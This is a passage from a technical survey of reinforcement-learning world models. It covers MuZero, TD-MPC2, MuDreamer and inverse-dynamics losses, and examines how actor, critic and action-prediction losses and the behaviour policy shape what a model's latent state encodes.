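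They then listed every possible action sequence of the length given in the table and ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern appeared in all three environments and seemed clearer with more training, perhaps because the behaviour policy became more deterministic.

In Cart Pole, this could happen because the agent earns the same reward for every step the pole stays up, and a trained agent rarely lets it fall. A model that always predicts that reward would fit almost all of the recent recordings but fail on action sequences that topple the pole. He et al. did not inspect the latent state to check this.

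Most of these sequences are ones that no sensible policy would choose, so a third test used better candidates. He and colleagues saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Models were most accurate for the policy from their own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. If the model's evaluation of a better policy is wrong, planning has little chance of finding that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for different policies to earn visibly different rewards.

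### Why the agent can still play well

MuZero's policy network assigns each action a prior probability, and the search favours actions with a high prior until the estimated values outweigh it. This preference may limit the errors that a search over many alternatives should otherwise make if the model is unreliable away from the current policy.

He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same prior. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random continuations inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. As a control, they ran the same search with the real environment in place of the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, unguided search with the learned model failed completely. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree but did much worse than with the real environment.

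With the prior restored, planning in the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning in the real environment did. In Breakout, planning in the learned model did not beat the policy network.

The random continuations are a harsh test because they run the model on action sequences that were rare in its training, and for far more steps than it was trained on. MuZero itself uses the value network at that point instead of random continuations. However, the same procedure was run in the real environment, so the gap between the model's results and the environment's does come from the model's errors.

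Results from Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps support the idea that the prior protects the search from model errors. With the learned prior, the search stayed closer to the actions the policy network preferred than it did with a uniform prior, and the trajectories it simulated had lower prediction errors. He and colleagues conclude that the prior not only saves time but also makes planning conservative, because it steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

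They also speculate about why MuZero succeeds. Since the model adds so little when used for planning, its main benefit may be that it gives the agent a more powerful way to represent values and policies. Several steps of learned dynamics would then work more as extra network layers than as a simulation of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues had offered a different explanation. When they trained MuZero's network on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning, a standard method without search, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. They suspect that search provides better training targets. The two explanations are compatible, and the Q-learning experiment can't be used to distinguish them because it removed both the search and the learned model's training objective.

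Other results fit the view that planning at test time matters less than expected. In Atari, MuZero played well when it chose moves with the policy network alone, and using more than about 100 simulations per move brought no further gain. He and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Hamrick and others, in which planning at test time made no significant difference in most domains.

Go is a clear exception, since MuZero kept improving there when it searched for 10 seconds instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. It also matched a search that used the real rules. A latent state trained only on values and search policies can therefore support very deep planning, at least when the policy prior guides the search. He et al. did not test Go, and they warn against extending their conclusions to agents with additional losses.

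MuZero's model is difficult to reuse because the policy prior kept the search close to what the model saw in training. Training a new policy in the model removes that prior, and the model is least reliable where the new policy differs most from the old one. Low error on the agent's own games does not rule out large errors under the new policy.

These experiments don't show how much of the error comes from the latent state. The encoder may have discarded information that the old policy did not need, or the dynamics network may have been trained on too few examples of the unusual actions. He et al. did not probe the latent states or compare the model with one trained with reconstruction. Reconstruction would not necessarily have helped, since DreamerV3's model also failed under an outside policy in Lu et al.'s Pong experiments.

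### How TD-MPC2 ties predictions to encodings

TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 control simulated robots through actions such as the force on each joint. Like MuZero, they plan in latent space, but they also train the predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next observation.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train the model on short recorded sequences. The encoder $e$ turns the first observation into a latent state $s_0=e(x_0)$. The dynamics network then predicts each following state $\hat s_{t+1}$ from the one before it and the recorded action. The loss has three parts:

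$$L=\mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^{H}\rho^t\Big[\underbrace{\lVert\hat s_{t+1}-\mathrm{sg}(e(x_{t+1}))\rVert^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t,r_t)}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t,q_t)}_{\text{value}}\Big]$$

CE stands for cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the target, and $\rho$ gives later steps less weight. The value network predicts $\hat q_t$, the return after taking a particular action. Its target is

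$$q_t=r_t+\gamma\,\bar Q\big(\hat s_{t+1},\pi(\hat s_{t+1})\big)$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the value network and $\pi$ is the policy network.

Hansen and colleagues optimise the encoder, dynamics, reward and value networks jointly on this sum, so all three losses update the encoder. The gradients reach the encoder only through the first observation of each sequence, because the dynamics network produces the later states and a stop-gradient blocks the path through the encoded targets. The policy network has a separate loss, which favours actions with high predicted value and some randomness. The paper specifies that this loss updates only the policy network. The policy can still influence the latent state through the value target, which depends on the action $\pi$ would take next.

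| Loss | Updates MuZero's encoder | Updates TD-MPC2's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction | Yes, except in board games | Yes |
| Value prediction | Yes | Yes |
| Policy | Yes, by predicting the search policy | No |
| Match between predicted and encoded latent states | Not used | Yes, through the predicted state |
| Image reconstruction | Not used | Not used |

The first TD-MPC, from 2022, most likely has the same gradient routes. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified version of TD-MPC's objective with the same three losses and the same stop-gradient on the encoded target. Hansen and colleagues list the changes between the two versions in detail and mention no new route.

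TD-MPC used squared errors for rewards and values, so tasks with large rewards produced large errors and unstable training. In those tasks, the reward and value gradients would also have outweighed the consistency gradient in the encoder. TD-MPC2 replaced the squared errors with cross-entropy losses, whose size does not depend on the size of the rewards.

The consistency loss penalizes the mismatch in the earlier example, where the encoder produced (0.3, 0.5) and the dynamics network predicted (0.8, 0). MuZero's loss does not penalize this pair, while TD-MPC2's consistency loss is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. Now suppose that a robot arm pushes a cup aside and neither the reward nor the value changes. In MuZero, the predicted latent state can leave the cup where it was without increasing the loss. In TD-MPC2, if the encoder's output depends on the cup's position, the dynamics network has to predict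 where the cup goes.

But the consistency loss does not force the encoder to encode information about the cup. A constant latent state would satisfy the loss perfectly, and so would one that merges rooms P and Q. Only the reward and value losses penalise missing information, and only where it affects rewards or values. TD-MPC2 also rescales its latent state so that the numbers in each small group are positive and sum to one, which keeps training stable but does not rule out a constant state. The consistency loss therefore helps the latent state capture how its own contents change, but does not guarantee that those contents include what another policy would need.

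No experiment has yet separated these effects. Hansen et al. tested many design choices, including the actor, the normalisation and the number of value networks, but they report no test that removes one of the three losses or reads out the latent state. He et al. expect that richer training signals, such as reconstruction or consistency between latent states, could help a model generalise when data are scarce, but leave this to future work. A direct check would be to rank action sequences by likelihood and measure the error of TD-MPC2's model on each.

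Such a check would matter because TD-MPC2's planner relies on the model's predictions for actions that the policy would not propose. The planner samples many action sequences from a Gaussian distribution and takes some others from the policy network. It scores them all with predicted rewards and a final value, then shifts the distribution towards the best.

Hansen and colleagues also trained a single model on 80 tasks, using recordings from 240 agents whose behaviour ranged from random to expert. Training on so many reward functions and policies should leave less room for shortcuts tied to any one of them. However, the encoder also receives a learned code for the current task, so it can represent the same observation differently for each task. Varied training data therefore does not by itself produce one latent state that serves every task. The task codes are weak evidence of what joint training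 emphasises. In a two-dimensional plot of the codes, tasks that shared a body or objects lay closer together than tasks that shared a goal.

### Whose value the latent state learns

TD-MPC2's value loss mixes two policies. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) points out that the planner chooses the recorded actions, while the policy network chooses the next action in the value target. Suppose a recorded action earns nothing at once but leads to a state where the planner would collect a reward of 1 and the policy network only 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the target is 0.5. Since the value loss also updates the encoder, it trains the encoder to produce latent states that reflect how well the policy network would do, even though that network did not collect the data and never controls the robot by itself.

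Several recent variants of TD-MPC2, including TD-M(PC)², BMPC, BOOM and PO-MPC, train the policy network to stay closer to the planner. This should bring the value target closer to what the planner achieves. PL-MPC, by Boyalakuntla and colleagues, also changes the target itself, using up to three recorded rewards before the value network's estimate. In the example, the target would include the planner's reward of 1 if it arrived within those three steps. If the recorded sequence ends too soon, the model supplies the missing rewards by following the current policy network. The target is still a mixture, but it reflects more of the planner's past behaviour. A stop-gradient keeps the target calculation from changing the world model, so the new targets affect the encoder only through the prediction error.

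On a difficult balancing task for a simulated humanoid robot, PL-MPC raised the average return from 98 to 387 compared with TD-M(PC)², but with a standard deviation of 255 between training runs. On a running task, the average fell from 852 to 658. PL-MPC also changes how the planner scores the end of a sequence and how the policy network imitates the planner. Boyalakuntla and colleagues report returns and success rates, but not what the latent state contains. The new value targets may have changed what the encoder stores, or the gains may come only from better planning with much the same latent state.

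## What policy and action-prediction losses add to the latent state

MuZero trains its latent state to predict which action the search will choose, while TD-MPC2's policy loss does not update the encoder. Other world models learn to identify the action the agent took between two observations. This loss and MuZero's train the encoder to keep different information.

### Three losses that involve actions

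An actor loss makes an action more likely if it brings more reward than the critic expected. A next-action loss trains a head to predict the agent's next action from the current latent state, whether or not that action is good. MuZero's policy loss is a next-action loss with the search policy as its target. An inverse-dynamics loss trains a head to identify an action from the latent states before and after it.

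The gradients show how an actor loss differs from a next-action loss. Suppose that in latent state $s$ a policy network chooses "left" with probability $p$ and "right" otherwise, and write $\ell=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the two actions have average returns $Q_L$ and $Q_R$, the average gradient of the actor loss at the latent state, leaving out the exploration bonus, is

$$-(Q_L-Q_R)\,p(1-p)\,\nabla_s\ell$$

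If the network instead learns by cross-entropy to predict an agent that goes left with probability $q$, the gradient is

$$(p-q)\,\nabla_s\ell$$

The actor loss has no effect on the latent state, on average, where both actions are equally good, and little effect once the policy is nearly certain. With returns that differ by 1, the factor in front of $\nabla_s\ell$ shrinks from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. The next-action loss doesn't depend on the returns, so it keeps changing the latent state until the prediction matches the agent's behavior, including behavior that doesn't affect the return.

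Suppose a delivery robot comes to a junction with a gate. If the gate is closed, one route earns less reward than the other. If it is open, both routes earn the same reward, and the robot usually goes left when a lamp on the wall is lit and right when it isn't. The table shows whether each loss trains the encoder to keep the information in the camera image.

| In the image | Actor loss | Next-action loss | Inverse-dynamics loss |
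|---|---|---|---|
| The gate | Yes | Yes | Only if the robot's movement leaves the action unclear |
| The lamp | No | Yes | Only if the robot's movement leaves the action unclear |
| The robot's position and heading | Only if the better route depends on them | Only if the robot's choice depends on them | Yes, because the change in them reveals the action |
| A car that the robot neither controls nor reacts to | No | No | No |

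### Why inverse dynamics depends on the policy

Inverse dynamics may look like a question about the environment alone, since the head only has to work out which action caused a visible change. But the best answer also depends on the behaviour policy $\pi$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(a\mid s,s')=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,b)}$$

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) defines the inverse model by the same formula. The factor $p(s'\mid s,a)$ describes the environment, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ the agent.

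If a left button and a right button open the same door, the environment factor is equal for both actions and cancels, which leaves only the policy. If the agent presses "left" 90% of the time, the best predictor always predicts "left" and is correct 90% of the time, without using any information about the door.

A habit this simple need not change the encoder, because the head can store "usually left" in its own weights. The loss puts more demand on the encoder when the habit varies with the situation. Suppose a lamp is lit half the time, and the agent presses "left" 90% of the time when it is lit and 10% of the time when it isn't. Without information about the lamp, the head can do no better than 50% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0.693. If the encoder stores whether the lamp is lit, accuracy can rise to 90% and cross-entropy can fall to 0.325. The loss therefore trains the encoder to store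 the lamp's state, even though the lamp doesn't affect the door or what either button does.

The policy also matters when actions have different but unreliable effects. For example, on a slippery floor, the action "left" might move a robot left 80% of the time and right otherwise, while "right" does the reverse.

| What the robot did | Probability of "left" if the policy is random | Probability of "left" if the agent chooses it 90% of the time |
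|---|---|---|
| Moved left | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Moved right | 0.20 | 0.69 |

When the robot moves right, the best guess about which action was taken is "right" for one agent and "left" for the other, even on the same floor. The policy doesn't affect this guess only if every action has an outcome that no other action can produce, since the outcome then identifies the action.

The chain rule of information theory separates the two contributions:

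$$I\big((S,S');A\big)=I(S;A)+I(S';A\mid S)$$

The first term on the right is the information about the coming action that is already in the current state, and the second is the information that the outcome adds. In the button-and-lamp example, the first term is 0.368 and the second is zero. With a random policy and perfectly distinct effects, the first is zero and the second is at its maximum. A low inverse-dynamics loss, or a high score on a probe for the last action, does not show which of these two kinds of information the latent state contains.

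Theoretical guarantees for inverse dynamics depend on the policy that collects the data. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) uses the latent state to predict the first action on the way to a state several steps later, and compresses the latent state as far as possible. It proves that this method finds the part of the environment that the agent can control, provided that the data come from a random policy or from one that depends only on that part and covers it well. A policy that reacts to something the agent cannot control, such as a lamp, violates this condition. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) gives a simple case in which the method fails to find the controllable state, and proves that adding a model that predicts the next latent state fixes this.

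### What an inverse-dynamics loss keeps and drops

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) examines the latent state of a model trained with an action-prediction loss. The model has no decoder and uses no rewards. Its encoder learns from the sum of two losses, one for predicting the next latent state and one for inverse dynamics. Only the inverse-dynamics loss guards against collapse, in which the latent state is the same for every image.

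One experiment tested the model in a world of coloured dots on a white background, where the action moves one or more dots. With a single dot, almost all the variation in the 64-number latent state lay along two directions, which matched the dot's two coordinates. A grid of dot positions mapped to a nearly square grid in the latent space. Further tests varied how many dots the action controlled.

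| Dots | Dimensions the agent controls |
|---|---|
| Two dots that move separately | 4 |
| Two dots that move together | 2 |
| One controlled dot and one that moves randomly by itself | 2 |
| All of these kinds combined | 6 |

In every case, the number of directions with substantial variation matched the number of controllable dimensions. The latent state had dropped the randomly moving dot.

Ivashkov and colleagues drew the positions and movements at random, so the encoder had no habits to learn. Recordings of a skilled agent or a person would contain some. They argue that if the encoder collapses, the head can do no better than predict the average action, so any improvement on that guess rules out complete collapse. The argument is correct, but an encoder that stored only the lamp from the button example would also pass this test.

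Dropping uncontrollable objects from the latent state also causes problems if those objects matter later. A robot can't control a falling rock, for example, but the rock can block its path. The loss for predicting the next latent state would favor keeping information about the rock if the rock changed where the robot ended up. The dot-world experiment doesn't test this because the random dot never affects the controlled one.

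A latent state trained with inverse dynamics can also leave out information the model needs for its own predictions. In *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) wanted latent states with the Markov property, meaning that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. They show that an inverse model alone does not ensure this, so they add a loss for telling real pairs of successive states from false ones.

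In one of their examples, an encoder merges two of four states. If the agent has acted at random, one action from the merged state leads to a particular next state half the time. If the previous state and action are also known, that outcome can be certain. As with rooms P and Q, this probability of one half depends on the policy that collected the data.

The latent states that Allen and colleagues aim for are suited to policies that act the same way in all situations the encoder merges. An agent that chooses its actions from the latent state always does this, but a policy that sees the original images may act differently in merged situations. Predictions from a latent state with the Markov property could therefore still be wrong under an outside policy like the one in the Pong experiments.

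### MuDreamer: value and action prediction in place of reconstruction

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) removed the image loss from the 2023 version of DreamerV3 and trained the world model to predict values and past actions as well as rewards and the ends of episodes. Newer agents have appeared since, but its ablations remain useful because they separate the effects of the value loss from those of the action loss.

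The action head predicts $a_{t-1}$, the action that led to the current image, from the encoder's features of that image, $x_t$, and the previous latent state, $s_{t-1}$. It can't use the current latent state because $h_t$ already takes that action as an input. The gradient reaches the image encoder through $x_t$ and the recurrent network through $s_{t-1}$.

These inputs allow the action-prediction head to use information about the policy. The actor chose $a_{t-1}$ from a latent state for that same time step, though possibly with older weights, so the head can predict many actions by learning the actor's policy. The head also has the same architecture as the actor. The value head is also linked to the policy because its targets follow the recorded rewards, with the same 95% weighting as DreamerV3's replay critic loss. MuDreamer trains the value head separately from the critic that guides the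 actor, and that critic learns only from imagined trajectories.

Burchi and Timofte compared versions of the agent on 20 simulated control tasks, each with one million steps and three training runs.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with reconstruction | 739.6 | 808.5 |
| MuDreamer | 784.7 | 849.6 |
| Without the value head | 628.8 | 745.6 |
| Without the action head | 648.0 | 810.8 |
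| Without either head | 505.4 | 493.2 |
| Without batch normalisation | 689.5 | 820.7 |

Removing the value head lowered the score by 156 points on average, removing the action head lowered it by 137, and removing both lowered it by 279. The two losses therefore hardly substitute for each other, which suggests that they help the latent state in different ways. The scores do not show whether the action head helped by teaching the model about the effects of actions or about the policy.

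Batch normalisation rescales each feature so that it varies across the examples in a training batch. Without it, MuDreamer's encoder produced constant features on some tasks, and the agent failed to learn those tasks. In Ivashkov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, inverse dynamics prevented collapse by itself. The results may differ because MuDreamer's action head also reads the recurrent memory, which holds earlier actions. If an agent tends to repeat its actions, the head can use earlier actions to predict the next one better than a constant guess would, even when the encoder has collapsed. Burchi and Timofte did not test this explanation.

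MuDreamer had its largest advantage when videos of driving cars replaced the plain backgrounds. It averaged 517.0, compared with 83.6 for Burchi and Timofte's own version of DreamerV3 and 445.2 for DreamerPro, another agent without reconstruction. They trained a decoder behind a stop-gradient to see what MuDreamer's latent state contained. The decoded images showed the robot's body against a blurred or plain background, while DreamerV3's images showed the background and often left out the body.

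These pictures are direct evidence of what the latent state contains, but Burchi and Timofte judged them by eye and did not measure how accurately it held any particular fact. They also conclude from clear pictures on plain backgrounds that the latent state contains "all necessary information about the environment". This conclusion is too strong, because a decoder can draw a familiar scene from partial information. In the longest predictions they show, 59 steps without new images, the agent's own policy chose the actions, so these predictions don't test the model under another policy.

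### The World-Action Model: inverse dynamics added to DreamerV2

*Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model* (Han and Yilmaz, 2026) keeps DreamerV2's reconstruction loss and adds an inverse-dynamics head. The head predicts the action from the encoder's outputs for two successive observations, $e_t$ and $e_{t+1}$, before the recurrent network combines them with actions. Unlike MuDreamer's predictor, it does not receive $s_{t-1}$ or any other memory, so it can use the policy's habits only if they are visible in the two observations.

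Han and Yilmaz expect imagined states to also carry the information that the changed encoder adds to $z_t$, because the KL loss trains the dynamics predictor to match $z_t$. They base this on how the losses connect and do not measure how much of the information reaches the imagined states.

The training data came from CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm handles drawers, sliders and lights on a table. It includes six hours of recordings of people operating the arm by remote control. The behaviour policy in Bayes' rule is therefore human, and any habits the encoder picks up are the operators'. The encoder also receives readings of the arm's own position and state. Changes in these readings may reveal much of an action, in which case the loss would do less to make the encoder learn about objects from the camera images.

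After training the world model, Han and Yilmaz froze it and trained a policy on its latent states by behavioural cloning, imitating the actions in 50 expert demonstrations for each of eight tasks. They then improved the policy inside the frozen model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the policy in small steps. The baseline, DiWA, followed the same procedure with an ordinary DreamerV2 world model.

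| Average over eight tasks | DiWA | World-Action Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, according to the abstract | 59.4% | 71.2% |
| Cloning, according to the results for each task | 45.8% | 61.7% |
| After PPO, according to the abstract | 79.8% | 92.8% |
| After PPO, averaged from the results for each task | 83.7% | 92.9% |

The abstract's figures for cloning don't match the paper's results table or conclusion. The lower pair of figures is more reliable because it follows from the eight listed success rates. With either pair, the gain from cloning is between 12 and 16 points. The gain after PPO is probably about 9 points, not 13. According to the text, the new model also wins on every task after PPO, but it scored 75.9% on turning off a light bulb, while DiWA scored 77.0%.

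The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the action loss, because the World-Action Model trained for 230,000 steps and the baseline for two million. Han and Yilmaz report no run of equal length with the action head removed. The longer training could have helped the baseline or caused it to overfit the recordings.

They measured image quality rather than probing the latent states. Each model predicted 50 steps ahead using the recorded actions from 100 held-out sequences. The World-Action Model did better on all four measures, though only slightly on most of them. For example, the average signal-to-noise ratio of the images rose from 21.66 to 22.10, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 for both. The recorded actions again came from human operators, so the test covers the same kind of behaviour as the training data.

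The inverse-dynamics loss could help a policy that imitates people by adding better information about how the arm and drawer move, or by adding features that make the operators' choices easier to predict. Those features would be less useful for testing a very different policy in the model. Training the action head on data with random movements and then repeating the cloning experiment would help separate the two effects.

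### What shared and separate actor-critic encoders contain

The most detailed measurements of how actor and critic losses affect an encoder come from agents without a world model, whose policy and value networks often share one. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues reported that agents learned faster and generalised better when the two networks had separate encoders, as did Raileanu and Fergus. They suggested that the actor's and critic's gradients interfere with each other, and that a critic can train longer on the same data than an actor before it overfits.

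Garcin and colleagues proposed another reason, that the actor and critic need different information. In their example, a robot inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The best policy needs only two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic needs only a separate state for each possible value, which depends on how many parts are left. A representation compressed this far for the critic doesn't show whether the current part is defective, so a policy that uses only this representation can do no better than reject every part.

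They then trained three kinds of agent on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, using 200 levels for training. The table compares separate encoders with a shared one for PPO agents.

| Information | What a high amount means | Separate actor encoder | Separate critic encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | The features identify the training level | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | The features predict future reward | +37% | +41% |
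| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Two successive states identify the action between them | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | The features show which states follow each other | −96% | +324% |

The actor's encoder specialised in actions, while the critic's specialised in values and in how one state follows another. This held across the algorithms and benchmarks in the study, which included simulated robots filmed against distracting videos. A PPO agent with two encoders also outperformed a shared-encoder agent with four times as many parameters, so added capacity can't explain the gain.

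The actor's high score for action information is hard to interpret because the inverse-dynamics measure depends on both the policy and the environment. On the assembly line, the state "reject" already reveals that the agent will reject the part. The measure is therefore at its maximum under the best policy, even though the current state gives no information about the next one. In the games, the actor's encoder similarly captures more action information but almost none about which states follow each other. Its features may well reflect what the agent will do more than what its actions cause. Reporting $I(Z;A)$ separately would show how much the features reflect the agent's choice of action.

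Garcin and colleagues also link their work to that of Allen and colleagues with a proof. They show that a latent state has the Markov property under a given policy if, under that policy, it keeps all the available information of the last two kinds in the table. Separating the actor's and critic's encoders moved neither closer to this standard, and agents that kept more of the two kinds of information in total did not score better. So an agent can play well with features that might make a poor world model.

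### How the critic changed the actor's encoder without a gradient

In the table, a separate actor encoder held 37% more information about value than a shared encoder did, which is puzzling because no value gradient reaches the separate encoder. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The critic's estimates, which enter the actor's loss, might have taught the actor's encoder to extract value information. Or the critic might have changed the agent's behaviour, so that the recorded images themselves contained more of this information.

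To decide between the explanations, the researchers divided the information in the features by the information in the images. The actor's encoder extracted 89.3% of the available value information when shared and 90.1% when separate, which is well within the error. The images had become more informative about value. For PPO at least, the evidence favours the explanation that the critic changed what the agent saw. The critic could affect a Dreamer agent's world model in the same way, even if actor and critic gradients never reach it.

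The result about specialisation shows which way each loss pushes an encoder, and so what to expect if a designer uses these losses to train a world model's latent state. The size of the effect may be quite different in a world model, because these encoders were trained without losses for reconstructing images or predicting later states.

Another experiment in the study suggests that such losses can counteract the specialisation. With an added dynamics-prediction loss, the critic's encoder extracted more of the available action information (99.1%, up from 85.6%) and less of the information about the level (77.4%, down from 88.4%). These percentages are approximate because the method sometimes underestimates the information in images. All the measurements used data from the agent's final policy, so they can't show what the encoders would contain under a different policy.

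Whether an actor benefits from value information also depends on the data. Cobbe and colleagues' agent, PPG, has separate actor and critic networks but periodically trains the actor's encoder to predict values, which improves performance. But PPO improved when Garcin and colleagues removed the value gradient from the actor's encoder. They found that value training helped PPG only when batches were large and varied. They think this is because varied data lead the encoder to learn facts that hold in every level, whereas a small batch lets it memorise the values of particular levels.

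### One network for policy and prediction

Some recent systems no longer have separate modules whose gradients a designer could block. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes policies, forward models and inverse models as different parts of one joint distribution over actions and future observations. For a history $h$, an action $a$ and the next observation $o'$,

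$$p(a,o'\mid h)=\underbrace{\pi(a\mid h)}_{\text{policy}}\;\underbrace{p(o'\mid h,a)}_{\text{forward model}}=\underbrace{p(o'\mid h)}_{\text{prediction without an action}}\;\underbrace{p(a\mid h,o')}_{\text{inverse model}}$$

A network trained on the joint distribution has to learn the behaviour policy, because the policy is one of the factors. Both terms on the far right of the equation also depend on the policy. If every recording shows a person picking up a cup, a network that predicts the future without being given an action should predict that someone picks up the cup. That prediction is correct for the recordings, but it isn't evidence that the network can predict what would happen if the arm knocked the cup over. To predict that, the forward model would need recordings of such actions or some way to generalise to them.

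In robotics, "world action model" has become a general term for systems that generate both future video and actions. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, which builds on a network already trained to generate video. In tests on real robots, DreamZero generalised more than twice as well to new tasks and environments as leading vision-language-action models, which learn to turn images and instructions into actions.

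Such a gain could arise in two ways. Predicting video might improve the features that the action output uses, or the system might first generate a plausible future and then infer the action that leads there. In the second case, the choice of action depends heavily on the inverse model. Task success alone doesn't show which of these happened, or how well the network predicts the results of actions it would not choose.

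*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that act through text. Its method, PaW, trains a model with reinforcement learning and adds a loss for predicting the environment's response to each action. Both losses update the same weights. The model processes text in order, so the response can't influence the choice of the action before it. Once trained, the agent chooses actions without generating predicted responses, so any gain must come from the added loss's effect on the weights during training.

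The table gives success rates in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. GRPO and GIGPO are reinforcement learning methods that differ in how they estimate whether an action did better than expected.

| Model size and method | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with PaW | WebShop | WebShop with PaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 70.0% | 77.9% | 60.6% | 68.6% |
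| 1.5 billion parameters, GIGPO | 87.6% | 90.4% | 66.2% | 75.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.6% | 80.6% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, GIGPO | 90.8% | 91.8% | 73.8% | 76.7% |

The average score improved in every case, although scores fell on some kinds of household task. On questions that require a search, the larger model with GRPO gained only about one point, from 47.9% to 48.8%. These results show that learning to predict replies helps the agent act, but they don't measure how good its predictions are or what its internal states contain.

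Several design choices in PaW tie the prediction loss to the current policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues apply it only to the steps on which the agent was least certain what to do, because they expect those replies to be most informative. Once the agent has settled on an action, the consequences of that action may drop out of the prediction training altogether. They also weight the loss by

$$\lambda=1-\frac{\text{average return}}{\text{highest possible return}}$$

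for each group of attempts at the same task. An agent that earns 90% of the possible return trains on prediction at a weight of 0.1, and one that always succeeds doesn't train on it at all. This suits an agent that only needs to do well on its task. For a world model that should also cover other policies, it withdraws the training signal just as the agent's own behaviour becomes narrowest.

The prediction loss also gives less weight to surprising text. Replies contain random product names and identification numbers that no model could predict. If the model gives a word a probability of $p$, ordinary cross-entropy multiplies that word's gradient by $1/p$, which is 100 for a probability of 0.01, so these unpredictable words get very large gradients. PaW uses the loss $1-p$, which has no such factor, and skips words that the model already predicts with confidence. But a rare and important consequence,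 such as an action that fails for an unusual reason, also starts out with a low probability. The loss gives it as little weight as a random product name, so the model may be slow to learn action results that its usual behaviour seldom produces.

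## How policy information enters when actor and critic gradients are stopped

Stopping the actor and critic gradients at the latent state prevents their losses from updating the world model, but the policy can still influence what the model learns. The policy chooses the actions that the recurrent memory takes as input, and in some agents it also determines how much each pixel counts in the image loss. It also affects the training data, because the world model learns only from situations that some policy has reached. An experiment on actor and critic gradients has to hold these influences constant, for instance by giving the models being compared the same recordings and the same loss weights.

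### Past actions as evidence

An RSSM's memory holds past actions, which does no harm if the latent state also keeps the observations the agent based them on. If the state has lost one of those observations, the action the agent chose in response becomes evidence about what the observation contained.

Bayes' rule shows why. Let $c$ be a hidden fact, such as the colour of a signal, and suppose the agent remembers all its observations $x$ and actions $a$. Then

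$$P(c\mid x_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})\ \propto\ P(c)\prod_{k=1}^{t}P(x_k\mid c,x_{<k},a_{<k})\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\pi(a_k\mid x_{\le k},a_{<k})$$

The policy factors $\pi$ don't contain $c$, so they cancel when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, therefore call a belief computed from the full history "strategy independent". If $x_1$ is missing, the formula has to average over its possible values, and the policy factors no longer cancel because the policy determines which values of $x_1$ usually lead to the recorded action.

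*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and then has to reach the goal of the same colour. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the right goal, a penalty of 1 for the wrong one, and a small penalty for each step. A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals the colour, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal.

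If the agent follows this habit 95% of the time, a model that remembers the path but not the signal predicts an average reward of $0.95-0.05=0.90$ for going to the green goal from the upper path. The true average is 0 for an outside policy that picks its path at random.

The habit also weakens the training signal that would keep the colour in memory. If the agent picked its path at random, storing the colour would lower the mean squared error of the reward prediction at the goal by 1. With a 95% habit, the reduction is 0.19, and with a 99% habit, 0.04. This happens without any actor or critic gradient. Image reconstruction does little to keep the colour in memory, because the colour is visible only at the start and later images can be reconstructed without it.

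In Dreamer, $z_t$ could hold the colour at the start, and the next memory, $h_{t+1}$, could keep only the action. If the actor then tried "up" after a purple signal in an imagined trajectory, the model would predict about 0.90 for the green goal, although the real reward is −1. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes the same error in sequence models that choose their own actions, where the agent "mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task". To fix this, it proposes treating chosen actions as interventions, which reveal something about the task only through their effects.

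Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in the original maze and then added ice that pushed them from one path to the other. The average return over ten trials dropped, although the new routes were also possible in the original maze. This result shows that a habit can make a signal unnecessary. It does not show that Dreamer's memory would lose the signal, because these agents had no world model and their networks learned from policy and value losses.

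Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which an agent can use a compressed state without losing reward. The compressed state and the next action must predict the expected reward as well as the full history and that action do, and they must predict the next compressed state equally well. Both conditions must hold for every history and action. In the maze, a state that holds only the location meets them on the trained agent's usual paths but not elsewhere.

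### What a partial model learns

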